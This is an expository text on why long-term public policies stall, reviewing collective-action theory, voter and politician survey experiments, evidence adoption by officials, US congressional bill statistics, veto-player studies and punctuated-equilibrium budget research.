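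Olson argues that a single industry is usually small enough to organise, while business as a whole is a large latent group that has as much trouble organising as any other. This fits the American record he describes, in which particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes but business in general failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws. A rule aimed at five firms should therefore meet more effective resistance than a general tax. Olson thought his theory was of little use for religious and philanthropic groups, which is a serious limit when much of the support for a reform comes from charities and volunteers.

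Successful lobbying against a proposal does not show that the proposal was good. If the rule above cost the firms €60 million instead of €30 million, it would do more harm than good, and they would have even more reason to oppose it.

### Benefits that a later government can take away

The government that imposes the costs of a long-term policy is rarely the one that delivers its benefits. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) summarises three conditions, each of which makes one of Jacobs's three hurdles easier to clear: the government is electorally safe enough to lose a few votes, political leaders broadly agree that the policy will pay off, and institutions give the organised groups that bear the costs a reason to accept the bargain.

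These conditions concern more than who bears a burden. In *The Politics of When* (2008), Jacobs found that the politicians who redistributed least in British and American pension reforms made the largest sacrifices for the future. So a dispute over who pays can be separate from a decision about how much everyone should pay now for a later gain.

Even a safe government with good forecasts may hesitate to invest because it can't bind its successors. Suppose an investment costs the governing party's supporters 10 this term and will return 15 next term, when two parties are equally likely to govern. If the rival party would spend the money on things those supporters don't value, their expected return is only 7.5, and the governing party won't invest.

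In *Crises, Investments, and Political Institutions*, Andersson and Lindvall (2018) make a party's decision to invest depend on how far apart the parties are. They put policies on a scale from 0 to 1 and let $\alpha$ be the distance between the two parties' preferred policies. When the rival governs, a party gets a fraction $1-\alpha^2$ of the value it would get from its own policy. At a distance of 0.5 that fraction is 75%, which raises the expected return in the example to about 13.1, so the party invests. It stops investing once the distance exceeds about 0.82.

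Sharing power can solve the problem. If both parties govern in both terms, with a policy halfway between their wishes, each always keeps the same fraction of the value, $1-\alpha^2/4$. Even when their wishes are as far apart as possible, each party in the example gives up 7.5 and gets back 11.25. Andersson and Lindvall conclude that power-sharing governments are more likely to invest, although in Tsebelis's model every added veto player is a possible obstacle. In a crisis, sharing power is usually a disadvantage. If one coalition partner would like to keep a needed emergency measure for good, the others may block it because they could not get rid of it later.

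Research on politicians gives this account some support. Ogami cites a Swedish study in which local politicians who saw little risk of reversal were less likely to think that investing would cost them votes. The evidence on electoral safety is less consistent. Another study in Ogami's review found that House Republicans who had won narrowly were more likely to vote for environmental bills near an election. In *Why do citizens discount the future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) report an experiment that traced voters' bias towards the present largely to doubts about long-term effects and political commitments, and found little sign of impatience.

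Political institutions may also make it easier to compensate those who lose from a policy. *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* reports that climate policy is strictest in countries that combine proportional representation with regular bargaining between government and interest groups, which lets governments compensate industries that lose out. These countries also put more of the cost on consumers, which is consistent with Olson's argument because consumers are harder to organise than the industries that were compensated.

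### Telling the explanations apart

All five explanations can produce the same public record of hearings and expressions of concern but no vote. They differ in what the reluctant parties object to and in what would change their minds.

| Explanation | What the reluctant parties object to | What should end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| War of attrition | their share of the bill | a rising cost of delay, or one side's defeat |
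| Uncertainty about who gains | the risk of being among the losers | better information about individual effects |
| Coordination failure | moving alone, or the version others prefer | a firm commitment by enough of the others |
| Concentrated costs | the reform itself | compensation for the few, or an event that mobilises the many |
| Fear of a later government | relying on the promised benefit | shared power, or a benefit that is hard to cancel |

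The parties' statements are weak evidence of which model applies, because an industry that opposes any reform has good reason to say that it supports reform in principle and objects only to the details. Counterproposals are better evidence. A group in a war of attrition should be willing to accept a version of the reform in which its rival bears the burden, whereas a group facing concentrated costs may have no version to offer. If nobody makes a counterproposal, low salience may be a better explanation than any of the five models.

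A war of attrition and uncertainty about who gains can both end with people supporting a plan they once opposed, but the timing differs. In a war of attrition, opponents give in before the reform takes effect, once delay has become expensive. In Fernandez and Rodrik's explanation, many opponents change their minds only after enactment, when they discover that they are among the winners. Polls taken just before the law takes effect and a few years later could show the difference, provided nothing else changed opinion in the meantime.

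The best evidence of a coordination failure comes from what happens after one large country commits itself. If its neighbours follow without payment or penalty and then keep to the arrangement, they were probably waiting for a partner. If they start cheating, the situation was closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

A refusal of compensation is harder to interpret. People who would lose from a policy may refuse because the sum is too small, as they would if concentrated costs were the only problem, or because they expect a later majority to stop the payments. Offering to pay the same sum in advance would separate these explanations, because only people who feared a broken promise should then accept.

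## Experiments on voters and officials

Voters who reject a policy that would bring benefits in 40 years may be impatient, or they may doubt that the benefits will arrive. An ordinary opinion poll can't distinguish between these reasons. Suppose an impatient voter discounts benefits at 3% a year, while a doubtful voter doesn't mind waiting but sees a 3% chance each year that some government will divert the money. The impatient voter values a benefit 40 years away at about 31% of its full worth, and the doubtful voter at about 30%. Both value a benefit five years away at about 86%.

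A government can do little about impatience, but it can reduce doubt, for example by putting the money in a fund that later governments can't easily spend on something else. To find out whether impatience or doubt matters more, researchers show randomly chosen groups different versions of the same policy and compare how much each group supports it.

### Delay and doubt

In *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), Jacobs and Matthews ran an online experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,067 US adults. Each person read a short brief on Social Security, the public pension scheme. According to the brief, the scheme would run short of money if Congress did nothing, and workers would then pay $300 a year more in tax while pensioners received $300 a year less. A much smaller tax rise and benefit cut now would prevent this. Jacobs and Matthews randomly varied whether the shortfall would come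 in 5, 10 or 40 years.

Average support for the reform was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.10 higher when the shortfall was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away, about the same as the difference associated with a college degree. About half of the drop came between 5 and 10 years. The rest, between 10 and 40 years, was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment may understate the effect of a 40-year delay, because many people did not fully accept the date. When asked afterwards when the trouble would start, half of those who had read "40 years" answered 20 years or less.

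A sensible investor might also prefer the five-year version, because if the costs and benefits are the same size, the reform returns about 15% a year when the benefits start in 5 years and about 2% when they start in 40. Jacobs and Matthews therefore gave some people versions in which benefits that started later were larger, which kept the return the same. This made no detectable difference to the effect of delay. People noticed the date but apparently not the return.

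The evidence that doubt explains the effect is less direct. Jacobs and Matthews told some people that experts agreed the plan would work, but this barely changed how likely people thought it was to succeed. The effect of delay also did not differ between people with high and low trust in government, as measured by the standard three questions. One of those questions, on whether government wastes taxes, seemed to matter, but the result was not statistically significant. It became significant when they looked only at willingness to pay the reform's costs, and stronger still when they left out everyone who had been told that experts agreed. Among the remaining people, moving the benefits from 5 to 40 years away cut willingness to pay by 18.4 points out of 100 for those with low trust and had no detectable effect for those with high trust.

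Jacobs and Matthews had a reason for each of these steps, but trying several versions of a test makes it more likely that one will succeed by chance. They also measured trust rather than assigning it at random, so people with high trust may have differed in other ways. And "high trust" mostly meant believing that government wastes some tax money rather than a lot, since only 19 people thought it didn't waste very much.

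The published version of the study added a second round of interviews in the summer of 2008. Jacobs and Matthews checked whether trusting people had read the brief less carefully, and found that trust had no significant effect on reading time or on when people expected the shortfall. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), Jacobs and Matthews report that the reassurance significantly reduced the effect of delay, which it had not done in the first round alone. The results suggest that doubt is a large part of the explanation, but they come from one reform in one country.

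### Who looks after the money

A stronger test is to change something that affects trust and see whether support changes too. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, argue that support for public investment depends on whether institutions make the promised benefits believable. They ran three online experiments with representative samples of US adults. In one, all participants considered raising the petrol tax by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges, but the researchers randomly varied which body would be in charge of the work.

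In *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods with their taxes*, Jacobs and Matthews (2015) found that support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would do the work than when Congress would oversee it. Among conservatives, replacing Congress with local governments doubled support. They attribute the difference to how confident people were that each body would keep its promises. Some of it could reflect other things people associate with the bodies, such as engineering skill or knowledge of local roads.

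The other two experiments varied budget rules. People were more willing to pay when the law put revenue from the new tax in a separate account for a single purpose. Giving the budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure them. Voters who distrust politicians apparently don't trust independent experts much more, so a reformer who wants public support may do better with a legal limit on how the money is spent than with a new agency.

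Flores-Macías found something similar in a survey experiment in Mexico on taxes for public safety. Support rose when the law reserved the revenue for that purpose, let civil society groups oversee the spending, or set an end date for the tax. An end date is less useful for a long-horizon policy than for one that works quickly, because a tax that expires after five years can't easily pay for something whose benefits begin in year 15.

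### How long people will wait

Experiments outside the United States suggest that voters are fairly patient. In February 2019, researchers asked about 830 Finns, matched to the voting-age population, to choose between two invented policies, and repeated this seven times with new pairs. The policies varied at random in seven respects, including subject, cost, likelihood of success and when the benefits would arrive.

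Policies with benefits in 5–10 years were as popular as policies with benefits within two years. A wait of 20–30 years lowered the chance that people would choose a policy by 3.7 percentage points, but a large tax increase lowered it by about 19 points. Decisions by the EU instead of national or local authorities lowered it by almost 6 points. Disagreement between politicians and experts lowered it by about 6 points, whichever side was in favour.

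Even small costs may reduce support for a policy when its benefits are distant. A small tax increase hardly changed support for policies with early benefits, but it lowered support by about 7 points when the benefits were 20–30 years away. This difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested many such combinations.

Trust in politics did not change how much the Finns minded waiting. The Finnish study measured general trust in parliament, parties and politicians, which had made no difference in the American study either, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Only 87 of the Finns had high trust, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

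Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested whether people lose interest in benefits they won't live to see. In April 2023, each of 2,405 people in the UK made eight choices between policies that would save British lives. The policies varied in cost, subject, number of lives saved and how long the benefits would take to arrive. Some people saw this delay in years, and others read that the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after it or long after it.

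If people cared mainly about their own lifetimes, support for a policy should drop sharply once its delay reaches about the time they expect to die. To test this, Barnfield recruited three age groups of about 800 people each. The table shows how much less likely each group was to choose a policy when a delay moved it from before their likely death to after it, and when both dates fell well after their likely death.

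| Age | Delay crossing the likely end of life | Fall in support (points) | Fall from 65 to 100 years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | from 50 to 65 years | 4 | 12 |
| 35–54 | from 30 to 50 years | 7 | 10 |
| 55 and over | from 10 to 30 years | 10 | 8 |

Support fell gradually as the delay grew to a century, and at a similar pace for parents and people without children. Among people aged 55 and over, a delay of 100 years instead of 10 cut the chance of choosing a policy by 32 percentage points. The number of lives saved usually mattered more than the delay, and people much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving 500 within their lifetime.

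This differs from the Social Security experiment, where a larger later benefit did not help. The difference may arise because numbers of lives are easier to compare than rates of return. It may also arise because the policies in the UK experiment cost respondents nothing personally, as the stated price was for the whole government. In the American experiment, the effect of delay was larger when the question mentioned willingness to pay. Barnfield suggests that uncertainty explains why people prefer earlier benefits, but the experiment did not vary uncertainty.

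Impatience may also have some effect. *Valuing the Future* (2024) examines a US panel of 9,500 adults interviewed in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Becoming a parent raised support for immediate climate action by 4.3 points compared with similar people who did not have a child, and the increase persisted up to two years later. In two further experiments, prompting people to think about children made them value the future more and raised their support for climate policy. The panel estimate rests on only 187 new parents, and the survey question asked whether climate change was serious enough to need action but did not mention the cost.

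All the participants read a neutral description and gave a non-binding answer. In a real campaign, opponents would repeatedly tell them about the costs and the chance of failure. The experiments are therefore better evidence of why people hesitate than of how many would support a particular law after a year of argument.

### What politicians think voters want

Voters' patience makes long-term laws easier to pass only if politicians know about it. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, asked more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada to imagine voting on what to do about a bridge in very poor condition. They could repair it in a few months and keep it open for another 10 years, or replace it with one that would last at least 60 years but take five years to build, disrupting traffic throughout.

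The politicians also rated voters on a scale from 0 (focused on the short term) to 10 (focused on the long term). About 48% chose a number below 5, and 35% chose one above it. Those who thought voters cared about the long term were significantly more willing to build the new bridge. Sheffer and colleagues found no meaningful effect of how soon the next election was. They could test this because election dates differ between provinces and many of the politicians answered in more than one year.

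That result fits poorly with the common view that elections make politicians short-sighted. An approaching election may matter less than a politician's settled opinion of voters, which does not change during the term. Some of those opinions may be too pessimistic, since support among the Finnish voters did not fall when they had to wait 5–10 years. But Canadian voters may be different, and politicians who like long-term projects may persuade themselves that voters do too.

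Politicians did respond to the disruption that repairs would cause. After the 2020 survey, Sheffer and colleagues rewrote the question to stress long detours and residents' frustration, which mainly affected politicians who thought voters were short-sighted. The new version also shortened the repair work from four months to ten weeks, making the cheap option more attractive. The two versions ran in different years, so other events could also have affected the answers, though the researchers could at least compare each person's choices for the 629 politicians who answered both.

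The politicians said how they themselves would vote, not what the council would do. A bridge is also an easy case for long-term spending, because everyone can see it failing and the residents who put up with the detours will drive over the new one.

### Mayors and tax letters

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied whether research changes the decisions of Brazilian mayors, who are directly elected and can decide many local policies themselves. The researchers worked with the country's National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association, and could observe what officials did as well as what they said.

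At the association's 2016 convention, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The other 937 mayors in the study got no invitation. A presenter explained how researchers evaluate policies and described studies showing that the letters increase tax payments, and mayors left with a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the team asked municipal officials whether their town was sending such letters.

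Among towns whose mayors were not invited, 32% were using the letters. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. Since 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, the average increase across all invited towns was about 4 points. Mayors who could not run again were as likely as the others to attend and to adopt the letters, which suggests that mayors weren't adopting them to win votes.

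The experiment shows that the session changed policy, but not which part of the session did so. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, although a third of the comparison towns already used them. The session may have drawn attention to unpaid taxes in general, but attending made no difference to whether towns used financial incentives for paying, another common tax policy. The experiment did not test whether a recommendation from the same people, without any studies, would have worked as well.

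Hjort and colleagues ran a separate experiment on beliefs with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, from 579 towns. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their town. The researchers then offered the results of one randomly chosen study, telling the official only where it took place and how many people took part. Officials could trade tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to get the results, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36.

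Officials who saw the results generally moved their estimates towards them, although about a quarter did not change theirs. They gave more weight to large studies, but the increase was probably smaller than is statistically optimal. They showed little sign of favouring good news or results that confirmed their existing beliefs, but the experiment was too small to rule out moderate biases of either kind. Hjort and colleagues note that earlier research on aid workers and other policy professionals, including Vivalt and Coville (2020), also found that evidence changes beliefs substantially.

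The location of a study made no difference to the officials, who gave results from the United States as much weight as results from developing countries. They believed evidence readily but did not seem to ask whether it applied to their town. Cartwright's warning about using evidence that "it works somewhere" to predict what will happen in a new place therefore applies to them.

### Cities that tested their own ideas

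*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a national nudge unit, a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate with people, such as the wording of a letter. The cities later adopted the tested change in about 20 cases (27%), even though they had run the trials themselves. This suggests that lack of information is not the main obstacle to acting on evidence.

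The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes the cities adopted. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) reports that when a trial's estimate suggested a change had made things worse, cities adopted it 25% of the time. With only about 20 adoptions in total, the study could have missed a moderate preference for better results, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

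The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had tested the change in a letter or message it was already sending, which made adoption more likely. New letters cost money, so DellaVigna and colleagues looked separately at electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, and found the same pattern. This points to organisational inertia, since the city sends the existing message again every year but someone has to decide to send a new one. Both researchers and practitioners had expected cities to follow the evidence more closely than they did.

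The cities did not choose at random which changes to test in existing messages, so those trials may have differed in other ways. For example, departments that already sent a message may have cared more about the problem. Still, the finding suggests that good evidence is not enough, because the governments were willing, the measures were cheap, and the results came from their own residents.

The Brazilian results seem more encouraging, but the two studies make different comparisons. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who heard favourable evidence about one policy with mayors who did not. DellaVigna and colleagues compared stronger evidence with weaker evidence among officials who already knew about the measure. Officials may act on hearing of a promising idea and pay less attention to how well it works. If so, an information campaign could also spread a policy that does nothing.

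### From one official to a majority

A mayor convinced by the evidence can order the letters, but an equally convinced legislator has only one vote. Attending the session raised the chance that a Brazilian town would send letters by 10 percentage points. Suppose a briefing raised every legislator's chance of supporting a bill by the same amount. In a chamber of 100 members who decide independently, the bill's chances would be as follows.

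| Chance that each member votes yes | Chance of at least 51 votes | Chance of at least 60 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 42% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 55% | 82% | 18% |

An increase from 32% to 42% among mayors means that about a third more towns send the letters. In the legislature, the same increase almost never changes the law. In a closely divided chamber, the briefing can decide the outcome under simple majority rule, but a bill that needs 60 votes usually still fails. The example also overstates the briefing's effect, because it assumes that every member attends and ignores committee chairs who don't schedule the bill. Real legislators follow their parties, so convincing one party leader could matter more than convincing ten ordinary members.

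Cost also affects whether officials adopt a policy. Reminder letters are cheap, they bring in money soon after the city sends them, and a mayor can stop them at any time. Late taxpayers lose by them but rarely hire lobbyists. Hjort and colleagues chose the policy partly because it was easy to adopt, and they leave open whether information would also be enough to get expensive programmes adopted, such as early childhood education. A contested national law has larger costs and organised opponents, and its supporters seldom have a set of trials to cite.

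The source of the information also matters. The mayors heard from their own association and from well-known universities, which gained nothing if a town sent letters. Legislators considering a costly bill hear from its sponsors and opponents, who have reason to select the evidence that helps them, so some distrust is reasonable, as in Ali and colleagues' model.

Whether better information helps also depends on why a law is stuck. In a war of attrition, both sides already agree that the deficit must close, so another study of it wouldn't help. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, the voters who reject the reform don't doubt its overall benefit. Research could win them over only by showing which of them would gain, and trials usually report average effects, which can't show this.

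The evidence from the American cities may be the most relevant to lawmaking, though it comes from city departments. If even a free change to an email depends on whether the city was already sending one, a proposal that fits into something the legislature has to do anyway may have an advantage over an equally good one that needs its own bill. This would be hard to test in a trial, because legislatures pass few laws and don't assign their procedures at random.

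## Statistical comparisons of countries, bills and elections

Researchers can't randomly assign procedures to parliaments, so they compare existing countries, bills and elections. These comparisons concern real laws and cover far more cases than the experiments on mayors and voters. Their weakness is that countries or bills that differ in one way usually differ in others too.

### How many bills become law

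Members of the 118th US Congress (2023–2024) introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions, the two kinds of measure that can become law, and about 1.7% of them did. The number introduced adds the first-year count in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) to the second-year count in the 2026 edition. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 34 laws from the first year, and the Archives' second-session page lists 240.

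The same records show where the bills stopped (joint resolutions left out):

| Stage | House bills | Senate bills |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 10,556 | 5,646 |
| Cleared a committee in their own chamber | 831 (7.9%) | 547 (9.7%) |
| Passed their own chamber | 660 (6.3%) | 275 (4.9%) |
| Became law | 178 (1.7%) | 91 (1.6%) |

Most bills stop in committee. Of the 935 that passed the chamber where they were introduced, only 269 (29%) became law, so it is not unusual for one chamber to pass a bill and the other to ignore it.

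The 118th Congress passed fewer bills than the earlier periods of divided government that Axios compares it with in *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). Adler and Wilkerson's *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* reports that Congress passed about 450 laws a term in the 1990s and 2000s. At that pace, the 118th Congress would have enacted 2.7% of its bills, which is still low. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 101 of the current Congress's 16,767 measures as completed by mid-2026. That total includes simple resolutions, which can't become law, and Congress may speed up before the term ends, as the last one did.

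The number of laws also understates how much Congress legislates. Adler and Wilkerson report that it passed about 750 laws a term in the 1940s and 1950s, filling some 2,600 pages, and 450 a term in recent decades, filling well over 6,000. The average law therefore grew from about 3.5 pages to more than 13, and it reached 16 in the 118th Congress. Laws have grown partly because members attach unrelated measures, called riders, to bills that have to pass. Axios reports that a stopgap spending bill of nearly 1,550 pages in December 2024 contained provisions on health care, investment in China and a stadium in Washington. The stadium measure became a separate law instead, but the table counts a bill as failed if its text becomes law as a rider. If that had happened to another 300 bills, the true rate of enactment would be about 3.5%.

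So a bill's failure is not surprising in itself. To show that legislatures neglect well-evidenced proposals in particular, a researcher would need to find that those proposals fail more often than comparable ones, but the official counts don't record which bills had expert support.

### Counting laws in countries with different governments

Every US bill faces the same veto points, so testing whether veto players matter requires comparing countries with different numbers of them. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) studied 75 significant laws on working time and conditions that 15 Western European countries passed between 1981 and 1991. Tsebelis predicted that governments would pass fewer significant laws when their parties were further apart ideologically, and more when they lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors. Governments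 whose parties were far apart did pass fewer.

Seventy-five laws is an average of five per country over the decade, so a few busy governments could have decided the result. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) joined other scholars in calling for further tests, and the later results disagree. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) reviews them. A study of Irish bills from 1949 to 2000 found only a marginal effect of the distance between governing parties, and a study of 52 international labour conventions in 17 democracies found no support for the theory.

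Angelova and colleagues then ran a much larger test, using more than 1,000 country reports written for businesses and governments to record about 5,600 reforms of welfare, tax, labour and economic policy in 13 countries over some 20 years. They placed parties on a left–right scale using election manifestos and compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything constant, such as its electoral system. Across all governments, the distance between the parties made no difference.

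The theory did better once they asked whose agreement a government needed. Suppose a parliament has 100 seats:

- Two parties with 40 and 15 seats govern together. Neither can pass a law without the other, so both are veto players. Political scientists call this a minimal winning cabinet.
- If a third party with 8 seats joins them, the first two can still outvote everyone else. The third party may be unable to block anything.
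- A party with 45 seats governs alone. It needs opposition votes, so some veto players are outside the government.

The table shows how many more or fewer reforms governments made each year in different conditions. The average was about 18.

| Condition | Change in reforms per year |
|---|---|
| Recession | +3.4 |
| Government one point further from its predecessors' position | +1.9 |
| Parties one point further apart, minimal winning cabinet | −1.7 |
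| Parties one point further apart, other cabinets | +0.5 (could be chance) |

In minimal winning cabinets, governments among the most divided made about a third fewer reforms than those with no internal distance. Subgroup findings often arise by chance, but Tsebelis's 1999 data had already shown the same pattern, with a significant effect only in minimal winning cabinets.

The main difficulty is measuring a law's importance. Tsebelis counted only significant laws and ended up with few. Angelova and colleagues counted each concrete change separately, even when several came in one package, so a minor adjustment to job subsidies weighs as much as a rise in the pension age. They also didn't separate long-term policies from the rest. Another problem is that parties that are far apart may govern together mostly when the country is divided, and that division could slow reform whoever was in office.

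The recession result fits Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition, in which delay ends once it does enough harm, although recessions also prompt emergency measures that had not been delayed. The election-year result is harder to reconcile with the experiments. Governments made about 20% fewer reforms in election years, but the Canadian politicians whom Sheffer and colleagues surveyed were as willing to back a long-term project shortly before an election as at other times. Campaigns may take up time that parties would otherwise spend on legislation.

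### Which countries accept costly climate policy

Finnegan's *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* finds the strictest climate policies in countries that combine proportional representation, which tends to produce coalitions, with regular bargaining between government and interest groups. This suggests that having more veto players, such as parties in a coalition, does not always make reform harder.

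Finnegan argues that proportional representation makes it less risky for politicians to impose a cost that voters notice. A party that loses 3% of the vote loses about 3% of the seats, while in a system of single-member districts the same loss can take away every marginal seat and its majority. Regular bargaining then allows compensation, which weakens organised opposition, so the two institutions make each other more useful.

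This agrees with Andersson and Lindvall's model, in which parties that expect to share power later are more willing to invest now. It also suggests that counting veto players misses an important factor, which is whether they can make and keep a bargain. The claim about electoral safety has less support, since the studies in Ogami's review conflict.

The small number of countries limits what Finnegan's comparison can prove. There are only a few dozen rich democracies, and they rarely change their electoral systems, so thirty years of data on one country give little more information about its institutions than a single year. The countries with both institutions may also share other traits that favour climate policy, such as high trust in government or a small coal industry. Finnegan's comparison is correlational. *Institutions and Climate Change*, a review of this research by Campos, Ginefra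 and colleagues, separates such studies from quasi-experimental ones, which use some accident that changed one country's rules and not another's.

### Voters reward relief and ignore preparation

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined what US presidents gain by spending money before or after a disaster. They matched the results of five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending and disaster damage in about 3,100 counties. They compared each county with itself over time, accounting for national swings and the county's previous vote.

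Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person over three years was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the vote for the president's party, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, was associated with no detectable gain. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

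Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1% increase in disaster preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 in damage in one cycle. Assuming 4% interest and projects that lose 6% of their effect each year, each dollar saves about $15 in total.

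The standard error implies a wide range for the single-cycle return, roughly $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably return less if governments had already built the most urgent ones.

Healy and Malhotra's tests don't point to impatience, although their paper's title describes voters as myopic. Spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as spending over three years, and preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term won no more votes than other preparedness projects. Relief won votes when it went straight to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but not when it met shared needs, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the results may show that voters reward direct payments, whether or not they dislike prevention.

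Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute that voters dislike spending on prevention. In large national surveys, most Americans wanted to spend more on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and they kept this view after reading opposing arguments. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues think that voters rarely hear about prevention because journalists cover disasters and the relief that follows. They also cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, which resembles the finding that many Canadian politicians thought voters were short-sighted.

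Both sides may be right about what they measured. People learn about the programme from a survey question or a ballot paper but not from a presidential election, so they can support it without giving a president more votes. The ballot measures may also overstate support for prevention, because officials tend to put measures to a vote when they expect to win. Healy and Malhotra report one hint that publicity matters. Under Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, officials gave visible grants to selected communities and worked with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote for the president's party held up better in those communities than elsewhere, by 1.9 percentage points, though the communities may have differed in other ways.

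Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party at the previous election also received more relief, 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of the vote. If presidents also favour counties where their support is already rising, some of the apparent electoral reward for relief comes from this targeting.

### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed in 1993 that policies stay nearly the same for long periods and then change abruptly. According to *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014), their theory of punctuated equilibrium holds that political and social forces hold back large changes until a disruption sets off a surge of changes that reinforce one another. Baumgartner and Jones call this resistance friction. Institutions add to it because a proposal has to get through several stages, and limited attention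 adds to it because a legislature can deal with only a few subjects at once.

The evidence comes from the distribution of changes, usually in budgets. Suppose two budgets rise in half of the years and fall in the other half, over 20 years. The first changes by 5% every year. The second changes by 1% in 18 of the years and by about 15.5% in the other two. Both have a standard deviation of 5%, so researchers need another measure to tell them apart. The usual one is kurtosis:

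$$k=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

Kurtosis gives great weight to rare large changes because it raises each deviation from the mean to the fourth power. It is 3 for a normal bell curve, 1 for the first budget and about 9.3 for the second.

Real budgets tend to resemble the second budget. The 2014 paper tested this finding in several ways and found it highly robust. *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* recommends replacing the measure with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, as more intuitive and more precise. The Gini coefficient for the size of the yearly changes is 0 for the first budget and 0.53 for the second.

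The shape of the distribution does not show what caused it. Wars and financial crises are rare and large, so a government that responded promptly and sensibly to every event would also produce many small changes and a few big ones. *Explaining Punctuations* (2013) describes several possible sources of large budget changes and tries to measure how much each contributes.

Comparing stages of lawmaking within one country is a better test, because the same events affect every stage. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) did this for the United States, Belgium and Denmark over several decades. In all three, friction was greater at later stages, as one would expect if the stages themselves hold back change. However, a budget and a parliamentary question are hard to measure on the same scale.

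Krehbiel's model explains only part of this pattern. In the example of 100 senators under a left-leaning president, a law that drifts from 60 to 61 becomes open to change, but the 60th senator accepts nothing below 59. Congress would therefore make only small corrections if it acted as soon as it could. A law moves a long way, say from 80 to 50, only if Congress left it alone while it drifted or if conditions changed suddenly. The large jumps in the data suggest that scarce attention or outside shocks matter as well as veto players.

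Attention can also fade before the work is finished. Late in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding, according to Healy and Malhotra. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top priority. The second question was narrower, so the true fall was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

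### Laws that expire

Many federal programmes need one law to authorise them and another to fund them, and the authorising law often expires after a few years. In *Problem Solving and Policy Focal Points* (2013), Adler and Wilkerson argue that much of the congressional agenda follows these expiry dates, so Congress revisits a subject when its law runs out even if nothing dramatic has happened. They quote a Senate committee staffer who said, "Nine out of ten times, we're occupied with expiring legislation."

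A law with an expiry date lapses if no new law passes. In the example of 100 senators, a law at 57 cannot be changed. If it expires, and having no law is equivalent to 0 on the scale, the median senator can propose 50. Everyone from senator 26 upwards prefers 50 to 0, which gives at least 75 votes, enough to override a veto. But supporters of the existing law have to bargain for it again each time it expires, which is a drawback for a long-term policy.

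Congress has debated this trade-off from the start. *Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation* (2013), another chapter by Adler and Wilkerson, opens with Representative Thomas Tudor Tucker's 1789 argument that a permanent law could be justified only if its purpose and circumstances would never change.

An expiry date puts pressure on Congress only if something is lost when it passes. The Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that wants tighter control of federal agencies, cites the Congressional Budget Office's finding that programmes under 410 expired authorisations were still receiving money in fiscal 2018 (*To address government dysfunction, Congress must reclaim its oversight responsibilities*). In practice the old law continued for those programmes, and Congress could put off renewal without anyone losing funds. Scott Adler has proposed limiting how long a programme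 can run on temporary funding before it has to shut down. That would restore the pressure, but it would also put useful programmes at risk whenever Congress failed to agree.

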